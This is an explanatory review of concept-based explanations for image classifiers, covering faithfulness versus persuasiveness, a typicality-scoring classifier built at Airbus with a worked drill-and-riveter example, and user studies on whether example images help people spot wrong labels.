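# Do people understand concept-based explanations of classifier decisions, and how can this be tested with operators?

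## What is a concept-based explanation, and what counts as understanding one?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph of a part, to one of several classes, such as "sound" or "cracked". Many image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. An engineer can inspect all of these numbers and still be unable to say why the network put a particular photograph in a particular class. Concept-based explanation is one approach that researchers in explainable AI use to explain such decisions. It explains a decision in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name or recognise, such as "striped", "has a beak" or "used for drilling". *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that older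 methods score raw features of the input, such as pixels, and those scores may mean little to people outside machine learning.

Concepts are closer to the terms people use when they explain things to each other, so we can reasonably hope that concept-based explanations work better. This has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends a good deal on how we define "understand".

### One decision, five explanations

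Galetić and Nottle (2022), in *Inherently Interpretable Knowledge Representation for a Trustworthy Artificially Intelligent Agent*, describe a classifier they designed at Airbus for robots that would work beside people on the factory floor. They ran it in a simulated factory. The classifier scores an object on physical properties such as size, shape and colour, and on its purpose, which the classifier looks up in a public database of everyday knowledge. It then picks the class the object is most typical of (the next section gives the formula). Suppose it classes a new object as a drill. There are at least five ways to explain that decision to the person standing next to the robot. Three of those below follow the Airbus design. The other two, the heatmap and the concept images, are imagined, because they belong to classifiers that work directly from photographs.

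A heatmap is an overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced the decision. Here it might mark the tool's nose and grip. The reader learns where the evidence was but has to guess what it was. This matters for a tool that Galetić and Nottle discuss, which looks like a drill but is used for riveting. Their program should class it as a riveter because purpose carries the highest weight, but a heatmap could highlight the nose and grip on both this tool and a drill.

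A weighted list of concepts would put "used for drilling" at the top and shape and size below it, and would give colour little weight, because a tool can be painted any colour. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a full list for a photograph that a classifier labelled as a bedroom: +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky, −1.3 for sofa, and so on through 37 concepts. The reader learns the direction and size of every contribution, but not how the classifier detected each concept or why it counts. Sky presumably raises the score for bedroom because bedrooms have windows, but the reader has to infer that.

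Concept images are a set of images that activate the classifier in a similar way, shown together to convey one concept. Müller's *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) says their advantage over heatmaps is that they can show what the classifier picked up in a region as well as where the region is. For the drill, the set might be five snippets of pistol-grip tools. The snippets have no label, so the reader must work out what they have in common, which could be the grip, the nose or the orange casing. The set can also be a poor match. The instructions for the experiment with railway scenes in *When more precision is worse* (2026) warned participants that concept images may be too similar to the classified image, too dissimilar, or ill-suited to the decision.

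Typical examples are a simpler form of explanation. The program shows its prototype, the most representative drill it has, beside the new object. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of twelve forms of explanation for people without technical training, lists prototypical examples alongside similar examples and counterfactual ones, in which changing a feature changes the outcome. An example gives the reader something concrete to compare with the new object, but doesn't show which similarities matter. The riveter also looks much like the prototype drill, so the picture would support the wrong answer about as well as the right one.

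The last is the written justification, which is one or more sentences in ordinary language. The Airbus sentence is that the object is a drill because it has the right size and shape and "is used for drilling". Anyone can read that in a couple of seconds, but it omits the weights, the runner-up class and how close the decision was. In the Airbus design, the sentence at least repeats properties that went into the score. Poeta and colleagues describe newer work in which a pretrained text generator produces sentences such as "This is a zebra because it has stripes". A reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which kind of system produced it.

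The field therefore needs two terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Persuasiveness is how far an explanation makes people accept the decision, whether or not it is right. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define a justification as a reason why the user should accept a decision, and do not require it to be faithful. Some authors call faithfulness "correctness" or "fidelity". "Plausibility", which Poeta and colleagues define as agreement with human reasoning, is close in meaning to persuasiveness.

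### Where the concepts come from

People can label the concepts in advance. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TCAV, in which the user collects images that show a concept and images that do not. The method records the network's activations for each image, which are the numbers the network computes between input and answer, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The direction across that boundary represents the concept. Analysts then measure how much the score for "drill" changes with a small step in that direction.

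The weak point of a concept-based explanation is the set of labelled images that supplies its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same simple method to explain one scene classifier twice, taking the concepts from a different image collection each time. With one collection, the explanation for a hockey arena included the concepts grandstand, goal and ice rink. With the other, the concepts were plaything and road.

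Alternatively, a program can find concepts without labels by searching the activations for recurring patterns. A method called ICE takes many images of one class and breaks their activations down into a small number of patterns, with the number set by the user beforehand. Each pattern then has a strength in each region of an image. People see the images in which a pattern is strongest and name it if they can. A pattern's contribution to the decision is its average strength across the image multiplied by its weight for the class. These contributions and a constant add up to a score. Kůr and colleagues point out, however, that this score comes from a version of the classifier rebuilt from the patterns and may differ from the original classifier's score.

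Engineers can also build the concepts into the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates a value between 0 and 1 for every concept, then computes the class from those values alone. The classifier therefore uses the concepts in its decision, which no after-the-fact analysis can guarantee. However, Poeta and colleagues review evidence of "information leakage", in which the concept values carry extra information about the class, so a value of 0.8 for "pistol grip" may encode more than the presence of a pistol grip.

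A classifier can learn its built-in concepts without people naming them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents a network that classifies through a limited number of concepts that it learned without labels. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) separates the choice of whether people specify the concepts from the choice of whether the concepts enter before or after training. The Airbus classifier has built-in concepts that people chose.

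### Five things "understandable" can mean

Authors call an explanation understandable on the strength of quite different tests. It helps to keep five senses apart.

| Sense | What the person has to do | With the drill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking the explanation | Rate it, or choose it over another | Calls the written justification clear and helpful |
| Recognising its concepts | Name them, match them, or find the odd one out | Sees that all five snippets show pistol grips |
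| Predicting the classifier | Use the explanation to say what the hidden output is | Says that the program will class the next tool as a drill |
| Noticing wrong features | Say whether the classifier relies on something it should not | Spots that the program goes by the orange casing |
| Deciding correctly | Accept right decisions and overrule wrong ones | Refuses the label "drill" for a riveter |

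Recognition is the sense of understanding that concerns the concepts most directly. In *ConEx* (2026), for example, participants see an image with one concept highlighted and pick the matching explanation out of five. They also say which of the five they can recognise and describe each of those in a word or two, so that the experimenters can check whether different people interpret a concept the same way.

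The evidence suggests that success at one of these tasks does not carry over to the next, and in each case the reason is understandable.

People can like an explanation without understanding it. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to use concept lists of different lengths, and most wanted the number of concepts limited to 32. But at that length, participants recognised on average only 56.8% of the concepts in an image, compared with 71.7% when the list had eight.

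Recognising the concepts in an explanation is not enough to understand how they combine. Someone can know what a bed, a sofa and a sky are and still have no idea what 37 positive and negative weights add up to. In the same study, even with only eight concepts, participants predicted the classifier's output 64.8% of the time. With example images instead of concepts, they did so 60.0% of the time, and the variation within each condition (±23.9 and ±30.2 points) was far larger than the difference.

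A person can also predict a classifier's decisions accurately while holding a false theory of how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated classifier would label curves, using highlighted stretches of each curve as the explanation. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. These were heatmap-style explanations, so the result applies to concepts only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair. Suppose a classifier identifies drills by their orange casings, and every drill in the plant is orange. A worker who believes it uses shape will predict its decisions correctly until somebody brings in a grey drill. Workers can predict the decisions without knowing that casing colour should not count, but they need to know this to notice that the classifier is using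 a wrong feature. An experienced operator knows which features should count for the plant's tools and parts, but a lay participant in a study may not.

Even if the worker notices this, the program is still right about all the orange drills, so overruling it every time would discard good decisions along with bad ones. Conversely, a classifier that relies on sensible concepts can still get a difficult case wrong. Participants in Müller's experiment judged separately whether the classifier had decided correctly and how well it had performed.

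Operators also have other things to attend to on the job, whereas in a prediction test their task is to use the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. One group of online workers predicted the AI's answer and was right 64% of the time with either explanation. Another group judged the meals themselves, with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, they still answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals, but only 48% of the time with the ingredient list. Yet they preferred the ingredient list and trusted it more. A prediction test alone would have shown no difference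 between the explanations, and a survey of preferences would have favoured the ingredient list, even though people using it corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

### Who takes the test, and on what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into the three types that most later work uses. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation with a formula, for example by how few concepts it contains. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. The prediction test, usually called forward simulation, is of this type, and Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person must give the model's output regardless of the true answer. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do all or part of their real task, and the experimenter measures the results the task is meant to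 produce, such as errors found. As a demanding baseline for this type, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by people help others do the same task.

The cheaper tests are useful to the extent that they have been shown to predict the results of the expensive one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as an open problem, and in the meal experiments the prediction failed. Time is one likely reason it might fail in industry too. Doshi-Velez and Kim give operating a plant as an example of a setting where people must understand an explanation quickly, and Galetić and Nottle similarly contrast a pilot, who may have moments, with a certifier, who may have weeks.

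Baer and colleagues say that user studies are comparatively rare in machine learning, where most authors rely on formulas. The concept studies that do involve people mostly recruit whoever is available. Ramaswamy and colleagues used an online labour market, and Müller recruited 33 participants from a university's volunteer pool. Jin and colleagues intended their catalogue for people including doctors, judges and other domain experts, but all 32 participants who helped develop it were laypeople.

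## How does a classifier turn typicality into a sentence or a picture?

The Airbus classifier gives an object a typicality score for each of its classes, and the explanation is built from the same numbers as the score. These numbers are few enough that a reader can follow a decision by hand, from the measurements to the finished sentence, and see what information is lost along the way.

### Objects as points, classes as regions

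Galetić and Nottle based the classifier on cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. A conceptual space has a dimension for each way things can differ, such as mass or height. An object is a point in the space because it has one value on every dimension, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. Dimensions that always occur together, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour, form a single domain. A property such as green is a region of one domain, and a concept such as apple combines regions from several domains, including colour, size and taste.

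Gärdenfors requires the regions to be convex. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) defines this to mean that any point between two instances of a concept is also an instance. If two shades are both green, so is every shade on the line between them. Gärdenfors supports the requirement with experiments on how people divide up colours and argues that convex regions are easy to learn. Ease of learning matters in a factory that has few photographs of its specialised tools. A program trained on photographs of a small drill and a large one can also accept the sizes in between.

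In prototype theory, a class has better and worse members, whereas on the older view an object either meets the conditions in a class's definition or doesn't. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that people organise categories around their best examples, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Galetić and Nottle follow Rosch by giving each class a prototype, which their program computes by averaging the class's labelled examples. The program then divides the space by assigning each point to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, this division (a Voronoi tessellation) always produces convex regions.

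However, an object can belong to a class without being typical of it. A right-angle drill looks odd but is fully a drill. A low typicality score can therefore mean either an unusual drill or something that isn't a drill, and the score alone doesn't show which. Gemel (2020), in *Granica i centrum*, treats the relation between typicality and membership as an unsolved problem in Gärdenfors's theory and proposes a model to connect them.

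### Two numbers for each property

The membership value μ is a number from 0 to 1 for how typical an object is of a class on one property. For a measurable property such as mass, the program learns μ from labelled examples, so a mass that is common among known drills gets a high μ for the class "drill". An object can be typical of a class on one property and untypical on another. Galetić and Nottle give the example of a dolphin, which is shaped like a typical fish but doesn't reproduce like one.

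The weight w is how much a property counts for a class. Colour counts for more with oranges than with apples, because apples vary more in colour. Galetić and Nottle cite psychological experiments to support the general principle that a property should weigh less the more it varies within the class. They have not yet used this principle to calculate weights, which they set by hand in the 2022 paper, leaving the calculation to later work. This gap seems to be common. Richard-Bollans, Bennett and Cohn remark in *Automatic Generation of Typicality Measures for Spatial Language in Grounded Settings* (2020) that researchers do not often discuss how they choose the central examples or the weights.

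A camera can estimate an object's size but not its purpose, so Galetić and Nottle look up purpose in ConceptNet, a database of about 8 million words and phrases and 21 million links between them. One of its 36 kinds of link is "UsedFor". A query about drills returns a list of uses, each with a number for how reliable its source is. Galetić and Nottle merge entries that mean the same thing, such as "drilling holes in things" and "drill a hole in something". They then convert the numbers with a softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For drilling holes, the resulting μ is 0.9999997.

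Galetić and Nottle call this a reasonable value, but ConceptNet's number measures how well supported a use is, while μ is meant to measure how typical it is. Softmax also exaggerates differences. If the numbers for two uses differ by 5, their μ values differ by a factor of about 150, so a genuine but less well recorded use gets a μ close to 0. And because the values add up to 1, a tool with two equally well supported uses gets only 0.5 for each, even if it is a perfect example of its kind.

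A more basic difficulty is that looking up an object's use in ConceptNet, such as what a drill is for, requires the object's name, which is what the classifier has to predict. In the simulated factory, Galetić and Nottle avoided this problem by supplying each object's use as a given fact. They suggest that a real robot could watch the tool being used and recognise the task.

### Working out the score

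The typicality score R of an object for a class combines the two numbers:

R = √( Σ wᵢμᵢ² ), with the weights divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

The object can be drawn as an arrow with one component, √w × μ, for each property, and R is the arrow's length. The program computes R for every class and picks the one with the highest R.

In an invented example, a robot encounters a new tool that looks like a drill but is used for riveting. Both classes have the same weights to keep the example simple.

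| Property | w | μ for drill | μ for riveter | wμ² for drill | wμ² for riveter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0810 | 0.0490 |
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1280 | 0.0720 |
| Colour | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 |
| Use | 0.65 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0065 | 0.6500 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 0.2560 | 0.8115 |
| R | | | | 0.51 | 0.90 |

The program correctly calls the tool a riveter. Use accounts for 80% of the riveter's sum. If the program had no information about use, it would drop that property and divide the other three weights by their total of 0.35. The scores would then be about 0.84 for drill and 0.68 for riveter, so it would call the tool a drill.

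In this example, the decision depends much more on whether the information about use is present and correct than on the exact weights, which were set by hand. If the weight on use changes and the other three keep their proportions, the two classes tie when use has a weight of about 0.20. An engineer who chose 0.40 instead of 0.65 would get the same answer.

R is also easy to misread. It isn't a probability, so an object can score highly for several classes, and the scores here (0.51 and 0.90) add up to more than 1. The formula squares μ before averaging, so one very poor match lowers R less than a reader might assume. R for drill is 0.51, whereas the plain weighted average would be 0.36. The classifier also picks the class with the highest score, however low that score is, so one with only drill and riveter classes will label a torque wrench as one or the other.

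### The sentence and the chart

Galetić and Nottle's sample sentence about the drill works as a template. Filled in for the invented tool, it becomes:

*This is a riveter because it is the right size and shape and is used for riveting.*

A worker can read this in a moment, but it is misleading. The tool's size and shape fit a drill better than a riveter (0.9 and 0.8 against 0.7 and 0.6), and the sentence presents both as reasons for "riveter". Galetić and Nottle give sample sentences but no rule for choosing which properties go into them. One possible rule is to give as reasons only the properties that favour the winner over the runner-up, and to mention the others as exceptions:

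*This is a riveter because it is used for riveting, although its size and shape are more typical of a drill.*

This version is a few words longer and shows the runner-up. It still leaves out the weights and the margin, so the reader cannot tell that one property decided the result.

Neither version protects against a wrong input. Suppose the program has the tool's use wrong, so that μ for use is 1.0 for drill and 0.1 for riveter. The scores are then 0.95 for drill and 0.41 for riveter, so the program wrongly chooses drill, with a higher winning score than when it was right. The template produces a fluent sentence about a drill that is used for drilling. The sentence is faithful, because the properties it lists did produce the decision, and a worker who has used the tool can spot the error because they know it doesn't drill holes. If the program has no information about use, the sentence becomes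 *This is a drill because it is the right size and shape.* It makes no false claim about use for the worker to catch, so the worker would have to notice that the clause about use is missing.

A chart can show each property separately. For the invented tool, the μ values look like this:

| Property | Drill | Riveter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | █████████ 0.9 | ███████ 0.7 |
| Shape | ████████ 0.8 | ██████ 0.6 |
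| Colour | █████████ 0.9 | █████████ 0.9 |
| Use | █ 0.1 | ██████████ 1.0 |

Galetić and Nottle draw the same information as a radar chart, with an axis from 0 to 1 for each property. The more the object's outline overlaps with the prototype's, the more typical the object is. They expect a user to see quickly how well the object matches the prototype and to gain confidence in the system.

The conflict between looks and use is much easier to see here than in the first sentence. But every property takes up the same amount of space, whatever its weight. A reader who counts bars will find drill ahead on two properties, level on one and behind on one, and may wonder why the program chose riveter. The chart would look the same if use had a weight of 0.10 and the program had chosen drill, by 0.80 to 0.72.

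Plotting wμ² instead of μ would fix this, because the riveter's bar for use would then be much longer than all the others. Galetić and Nottle's figure also includes a bar chart of R for four classes, which shows the runner-up and the margin. These additions give the operator more to read, and none of them reveals a wrong input, since a false value for use produces a bar as long as a true one. The program could also show its prototype drill and riveter beside the tool, and the next section examines this kind of display.

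### Is such a model inherently comprehensible?

In 2022, Galetić and Nottle called their representation "inherently interpretable", provided that people can put its properties into words. In *Flexible and Inherently Comprehensible Knowledge Representation* (2023), they make the stronger claim that the human collaborator can comprehend what the program has learned, and that this contributes to trustworthiness.

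The claim has some merit. Anyone with a calculator can redo the decision above, which nobody can do with a large neural network. The explanation also uses the same quantities as the decision, so a developer who finds a riveter classed as a drill can see in the table which value was wrong.

However, the arithmetic requires μ values as input. In the simulated factory, the simulator supplied each object's true properties, but a real robot would have to estimate them. One of the detectors that Galetić and Nottle tried, for texture, uses concept activation vectors, the directions inside a neural network on which TCAV relies. Galetić, Sheldon and Nottle (2024), in *Conceptual Knowledge Modelling for Human-AI Teaming in Data-Frugal Industrial Environments*, combine property detectors from publicly available software with common-sense knowledge databases. With such detectors, a worker can understand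 how the model uses the property scores, but the model can't explain why the shape scored 0.8 for drill. The detectors themselves may be as opaque as any other image classifier.

The words in an explanation may also mean something different to the worker than they do in the program. The 2024 chapter acknowledges in a footnote that each person's conceptual space is formed by experience, so prototypes and the exact meanings of words can differ between people. Galetić (2015), in *Towards the cognitive plausibility of conceptual space models*, also held that meanings are in the observer's head. If so, "the right shape for a drill" means close to the average of the training examples when the program produces it, but may mean something else to a fitter who has spent twenty years with one manufacturer's tools. One remedy is to build the space from people's own judgements of which things are similar.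 *Cheaper Spaces* describes this approach as costly and poor at generalising, and proposes ready-made language data as a substitute. A plant could at least check the program's prototypes against its own workers' idea of a typical drill.

The model also treats properties as independent, as Galetić and Nottle acknowledge, whereas people infer some properties from others. For example, they see a large hand-held object with a flat steel tip and infer that it is for hitting nails. An operator who reasons this way will expect shape to be evidence about use, but each property only adds its own term to the score.

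All of this bears on whether people could understand the model, but only a test with users can show whether they do, and the 2022 paper does not report one. Its validation consisted of talking to the staff who oversee Airbus's plans for AI and robotics, who confirmed that the approach was compatible with the company's vision of future industry. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives arguments that the model suits people in different roles, and the abstract of the 2024 chapter describes a use case in classifying manufacturing objects, but neither mentions a test with users. On this evidence, "inherently comprehensible" describes how Galetić and Nottle designed the model and is not a finding about how well users understand it.

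Both researchers co-authored *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI* (Zhang, Hall and colleagues, 2022), an Airbus-funded experiment that tested another kind of explanation. Zhang and colleagues explained an opaque AI with decision trees, which approximate its behaviour with a branching series of simple tests, and varied the depth of the trees. People learned better with a tree, and the benefit lasted after the experimenters took the tree away. Deeper trees made the AI's performance more interpretable to them and increased their trust. The shortest explanation may therefore not be the most comprehensible one. The same experimental design would work for the typicality model.

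### Two systems whose sentences people have read

Banaee, Schaffernicht and Loutfi (2018), in *Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, used the same theory and did show people the resulting sentences. Their program chooses the dimensions itself. It started with 72 leaves from six known species and eight measures of shape, such as elongation and lobedness. It kept the measures that best separated the species and grouped them into domains. It then represented each species as the smallest convex region around its known examples. They did the same with 78 heart-rate and breathing patterns in four classes, such as "spike" and "oscillation".

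To describe a new leaf, the program checks in each domain whether the leaf falls inside or close to the region of a known species. If so, the sentence names that species, and otherwise it describes the leaf's measurements in words. One leaf was described as "like Grey Willow, but it is round with a slightly serrated margin". Another was "not like any known leaf species". The Airbus rule cannot give that answer because it always picks the highest score. If the invented tool's looks were in one domain and its use in another, this method would describe it as like a drill and like a riveter, which shows the conflict but leaves the reader to resolve it.

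In an online survey, participants read a description and picked the matching image out of four. They were right 73% of the time for leaves (102 responses) and 79% for the medical patterns (98 responses), where guessing would give 25%. Most had a background in computing, and 20% of those who described their knowledge of the leaf vocabulary knew none of the terms beforehand. The wrong images were chosen at random, so many were probably easy to rule out. Choosing between a drill and a riveter that look alike would be a harder test.

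The wrong image participants picked most often was the correct image's nearest neighbour in the conceptual space 73% of the time for leaves and 76% for patterns. In a space that used all the measures without grouping them into domains, the figures were 46% and 29%. Banaee and colleagues conclude that their space captures similarity as people perceive it. A simpler explanation is that the program writes its sentences from positions in the conceptual space, so two leaves that are close together there will tend to get similar sentences, and readers will confuse them whatever the leaves look like.

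Participants also rated three descriptions of the same image from 1 to 5 for how well each helped them refer to it. The conceptual-space sentences averaged 3.62 for leaves and 3.76 for patterns. Sentences that mostly listed properties averaged 3.27 and 3.18, and sentences that only named similar classes averaged 2.72 and 3.36. People seem to like a comparison with something known, followed by the differences, which favours the longer riveter sentence above. But the survey tested whether the words fitted the picture, which they can do perfectly even when the classifier's label is wrong. Participants did not have to decide whether a classification was right.

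Wrede, Winands and Wilbik (2022), in *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, tried a different kind of template, which explains a decision by citing a regularity in the data, such as "Almost all flowers with a small petal length are Iris Setosa." The classifiers were decision trees, one for irises and one for types of glass. The program describes the object's features with words such as "small" or "high", then calculates what share of similar objects belong to the class. It doesn't check which features the tree used for that object, so the sentence can be true of the flowers but misdescribe how the tree reached its decision.

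Each sentence has a validity from 0 to 1, which measures how well the quantifier fits the data. The validity of "almost all" is 0 up to a share of 90%, then rises steadily to 1 at 95%. The validity of "most" rises in the same way between 80% and 85%, and that of "many" between 60% and 65%.

Wrede and colleagues interviewed nine people aged 22 to 31, all with expertise in AI, about sentences the researchers had picked by hand. Average understandability ratings ranged from 3.77 to 4.55 out of 5. Usefulness ratings were lower, averaging about 3.7 for most examples and 3.11 for the one with the weakest quantifiers. The interviewees knew the order of the quantifiers, but the researchers withheld the percentages behind them.

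The interviewees chose between pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence said that "almost all" flowers with a long petal width were Iris Virginica, with a validity of 0.73, and the second said that "most" of them were, with a validity of 1. Two-thirds of the interviewees preferred "most", and those who did thought it more accurate. But both sentences describe the same flowers, and working backwards from the definition gives a share of about 94% in each case. In another pair, both with "many", all nine preferred the sentence with a validity of 0.79 to the one with 0.27, mainly because of the higher validity. The shares behind those figures are about 64% and 61%, so a difference of under three percentage points made one explanation look good and the other poor to people who work with such systems. Several interviewees asked for clearer quantifiers, and two of them proposed replacing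 "many" with a phrase such as "about 60%".

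## Does showing typical examples help people judge whether a classification is right?

Examples avoid vague quantifiers. An inspector who sees photographs of earlier cracks beside a new photograph doesn't have to decide what "many" means. But the choice of which cracks to show matters a lot, and the program can make it in at least three ways. Suppose a classifier that inspects castings has labelled a scratch as a crack.

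The program can show the training images it treats as most similar to the new one. If it shows only images from the class it chose, a scratch mislabelled as a crack appears beside the cracks that look most like it, so the match looks good even though the label is wrong. The inspector can infer that the classifier was trained on similar images, but learns little about whether the label is right. The instructions in *When more precision is worse* pointed out that near-duplicates can even be a bad sign, because they leave open whether the classifier would recognise other images. If the program shows similar images from every class, a mixture of labels indicates that the decision was close, although some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed found such mixtures confusing.

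Alternatively, an explanation can show the most typical members of the chosen class, whatever the new item looks like. The inspector would see some plain, jagged cracks, and the straight scratch would look out of place beside them. But a correctly labelled hairline crack would look out of place too. Readers also need to know that the examples were chosen because they are typical. Most participants in the study by Jin and colleagues thought typical examples were ones similar to the new item, and only a few realised that they were seeing something like an average.

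A third option is to show where the item falls on a scale from typical to borderline, using a number such as the typicality score R. Items near the borderline end are worth checking again, but an item near the typical end can still have the wrong label, as the riveter did when the program got its use wrong.

Most experiments have tested nearest cases or close variants of them. A few have tested typical members or prototypes, but none of those below gave people a typicality scale.

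### Nearest cases and what the reader already knows

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 online participants handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Each digit came with the network's label and the three training images most similar to it. Half the digits were Arabic numerals and half were in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to the participants, who were native English speakers from the US, the UK and Ireland. Before each half, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name. They then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each label. In each script, 9 of the 21 labels were wrong, although the network was about 96% accurate.

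| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of correct labels that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Share of wrong labels that people spotted | 77% | 43% |
| Average agreement with wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on wrong labels | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Rated helpfulness of the examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

Judging from the published counts, the percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings of 3. If so, most people who gave any other rating to a Kannada error accepted the wrong label.

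Ford and Keane attribute the gap to experts' knowledge of how digits can vary. Someone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows that a 2 can have a loop, and that an 8 differs because its upper loop is closed. Three Kannada examples show some of the variation a digit allows, but not its limits. The participants don't seem to have noticed how much they were missing, since they rated the examples about as helpful for Kannada errors as for errors with Arabic numerals and spent no longer on them.

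Ford and Keane also conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot Kannada errors. Their experiment can't show this, because every participant saw examples. An earlier experiment that they summarise, by Kenny and colleagues (2021), included people who saw no examples, but it used only familiar digits. People who saw the nearest cases still recognised the network's errors as errors, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw no examples did. This is consistent with the nearest cases making a wrong label look better than it is.

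An experienced inspector looking at defects that turn up every week is probably like someone reading familiar digits. With a new product, or a defect that appears once a year, the same inspector may be more like someone reading Kannada. Inspectors would most welcome help with these cases, but the classifier is likely to have few good examples of them.

Results from other tasks are mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023) in which people over-relied on a confident but wrong AI more often when they saw examples than when they saw explanations based on features or rules. But in the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, examples worked better than a list of ingredients when the AI's advice was wrong.

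### Typical members instead of near ones

If the nearest cases make a wrong label look right, typical members of the class should reveal the error. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 online participants, using only Kannada digits. Everyone saw three training images from the class the network had chosen, and for one group these were the nearest cases.

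For the other group, the program first built a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel across all its training images. It then identified up to seven patches of the image that mattered most for recognising the class. Finally, it scored each training image by its difference from the prototype within those patches:

L = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Here N is the training image, P is the prototype, and each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one patch and sets the rest to zero (⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel). The constant ρ was 1. The program showed the three images with the lowest L. The formula doesn't include the new digit, so this method comes close to choosing images only for how typical they are. In a separate check on 100 digits, the chosen images were farther from the new digit than the nearest cases were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) and closer to the prototype (4.14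 against 5.55).

Half of the 36 labels in the experiment were wrong. People who saw the typical images agreed less with wrong labels than the other group did (2.49 against 2.83 out of 5) and about equally with correct ones (4.33 against 4.35). They also judged more of the labels correctly (70% against 65%) and took less time per item (12.9 seconds against 15.7). The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they rated the examples.

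A difference of five percentage points is fewer than two digits out of 36, and the digits were clean and centred, unlike most photographs from a production line. Still, this is the most direct comparison of the two displays, and people were faster and more accurate with typical members. The average ratings did not show the expected drawback, that people would reject unusual items with correct labels. But an average could hide a few such items, so a plant would need to check them separately.

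The typical example can be artificial. In *Example or Prototype?*, Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 73 students and research staff who work on safety-critical systems. The participants sorted heartbeats and simulated machine-sensor signals into two classes, using two reference signals for each class. They were right 73.8% of the time with real signals as references, 79.3% with artificial prototypes generated by one method, and 67.2% with prototypes generated by another. A good prototype leaves out the noise without taking on a shape that no real signal has.

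The result was less clear for participants without a background in machine learning, who are the most like operators. They did about equally well on the sensor signals with real examples (80.0%) and with the better prototypes (78.5%). They labelled the signals themselves, with no suggestion from a classifier to accept or reject, so the experiment measured how well people learn the classes from the references.

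Recent studies of prototypes often don't test whether people can judge if a classification is right. *ProtoSSL* (2026) asked participants whether the match between a prototype heart trace and a new one was "convincing", but a match to the wrong diagnosis could also be convincing. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer. It asked two groups of 25 people, one with prototypes and one without, to predict what an AI driver in a racing simulation would do. Prototypes helped people foresee the driver's failures but did not make them more confident overall.

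### Showing the other classes too

Examples helped most in an experiment that showed people examples from more than one class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, asked 33 staff at a US national laboratory whether to follow a classifier's labels for leaves from ten species. They defined appropriate trust as following a correct label and rejecting a wrong one. In each condition, 20 of the 27 labels were correct, so following every label would have been the right decision 74% of the time.

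To choose the examples, the program linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours, typically eight of them. Starting from the new leaf, it followed the shortest paths through leaves of the predicted species until each path reached a leaf of another species. It then arranged the leaves in one of three layouts:

- a grid, with a column for each species and the leaves most similar to the new one at the top
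- a tree, with the new leaf at the top and other species at the ends of the branches
- a graph, which added further links between similar leaves

Each leaf appeared either as a grey photograph or as a rose chart, a circular chart of the 14 measurements that the classifier used.

All the displays led to better decisions than the label alone, and with photographs people made good decisions almost every time. The layout hardly affected decisions when the leaves were shown as photographs, although people found the grid the most helpful. With charts, the tree led to better decisions than the grid. Photographs led to better decisions than charts by 1.9 standard deviations, a far larger effect than that of layout.

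These participants were not botanists, and their familiarity with leaves had no clear effect on the results. One likely reason examples worked so much better here than with Kannada digits is that the display included other species, so a person could see when the leaf matched one of them better. In both digit experiments, all three examples came from the class the network had chosen. The participants also learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right, which gave them practice that inspectors rarely get on the job.

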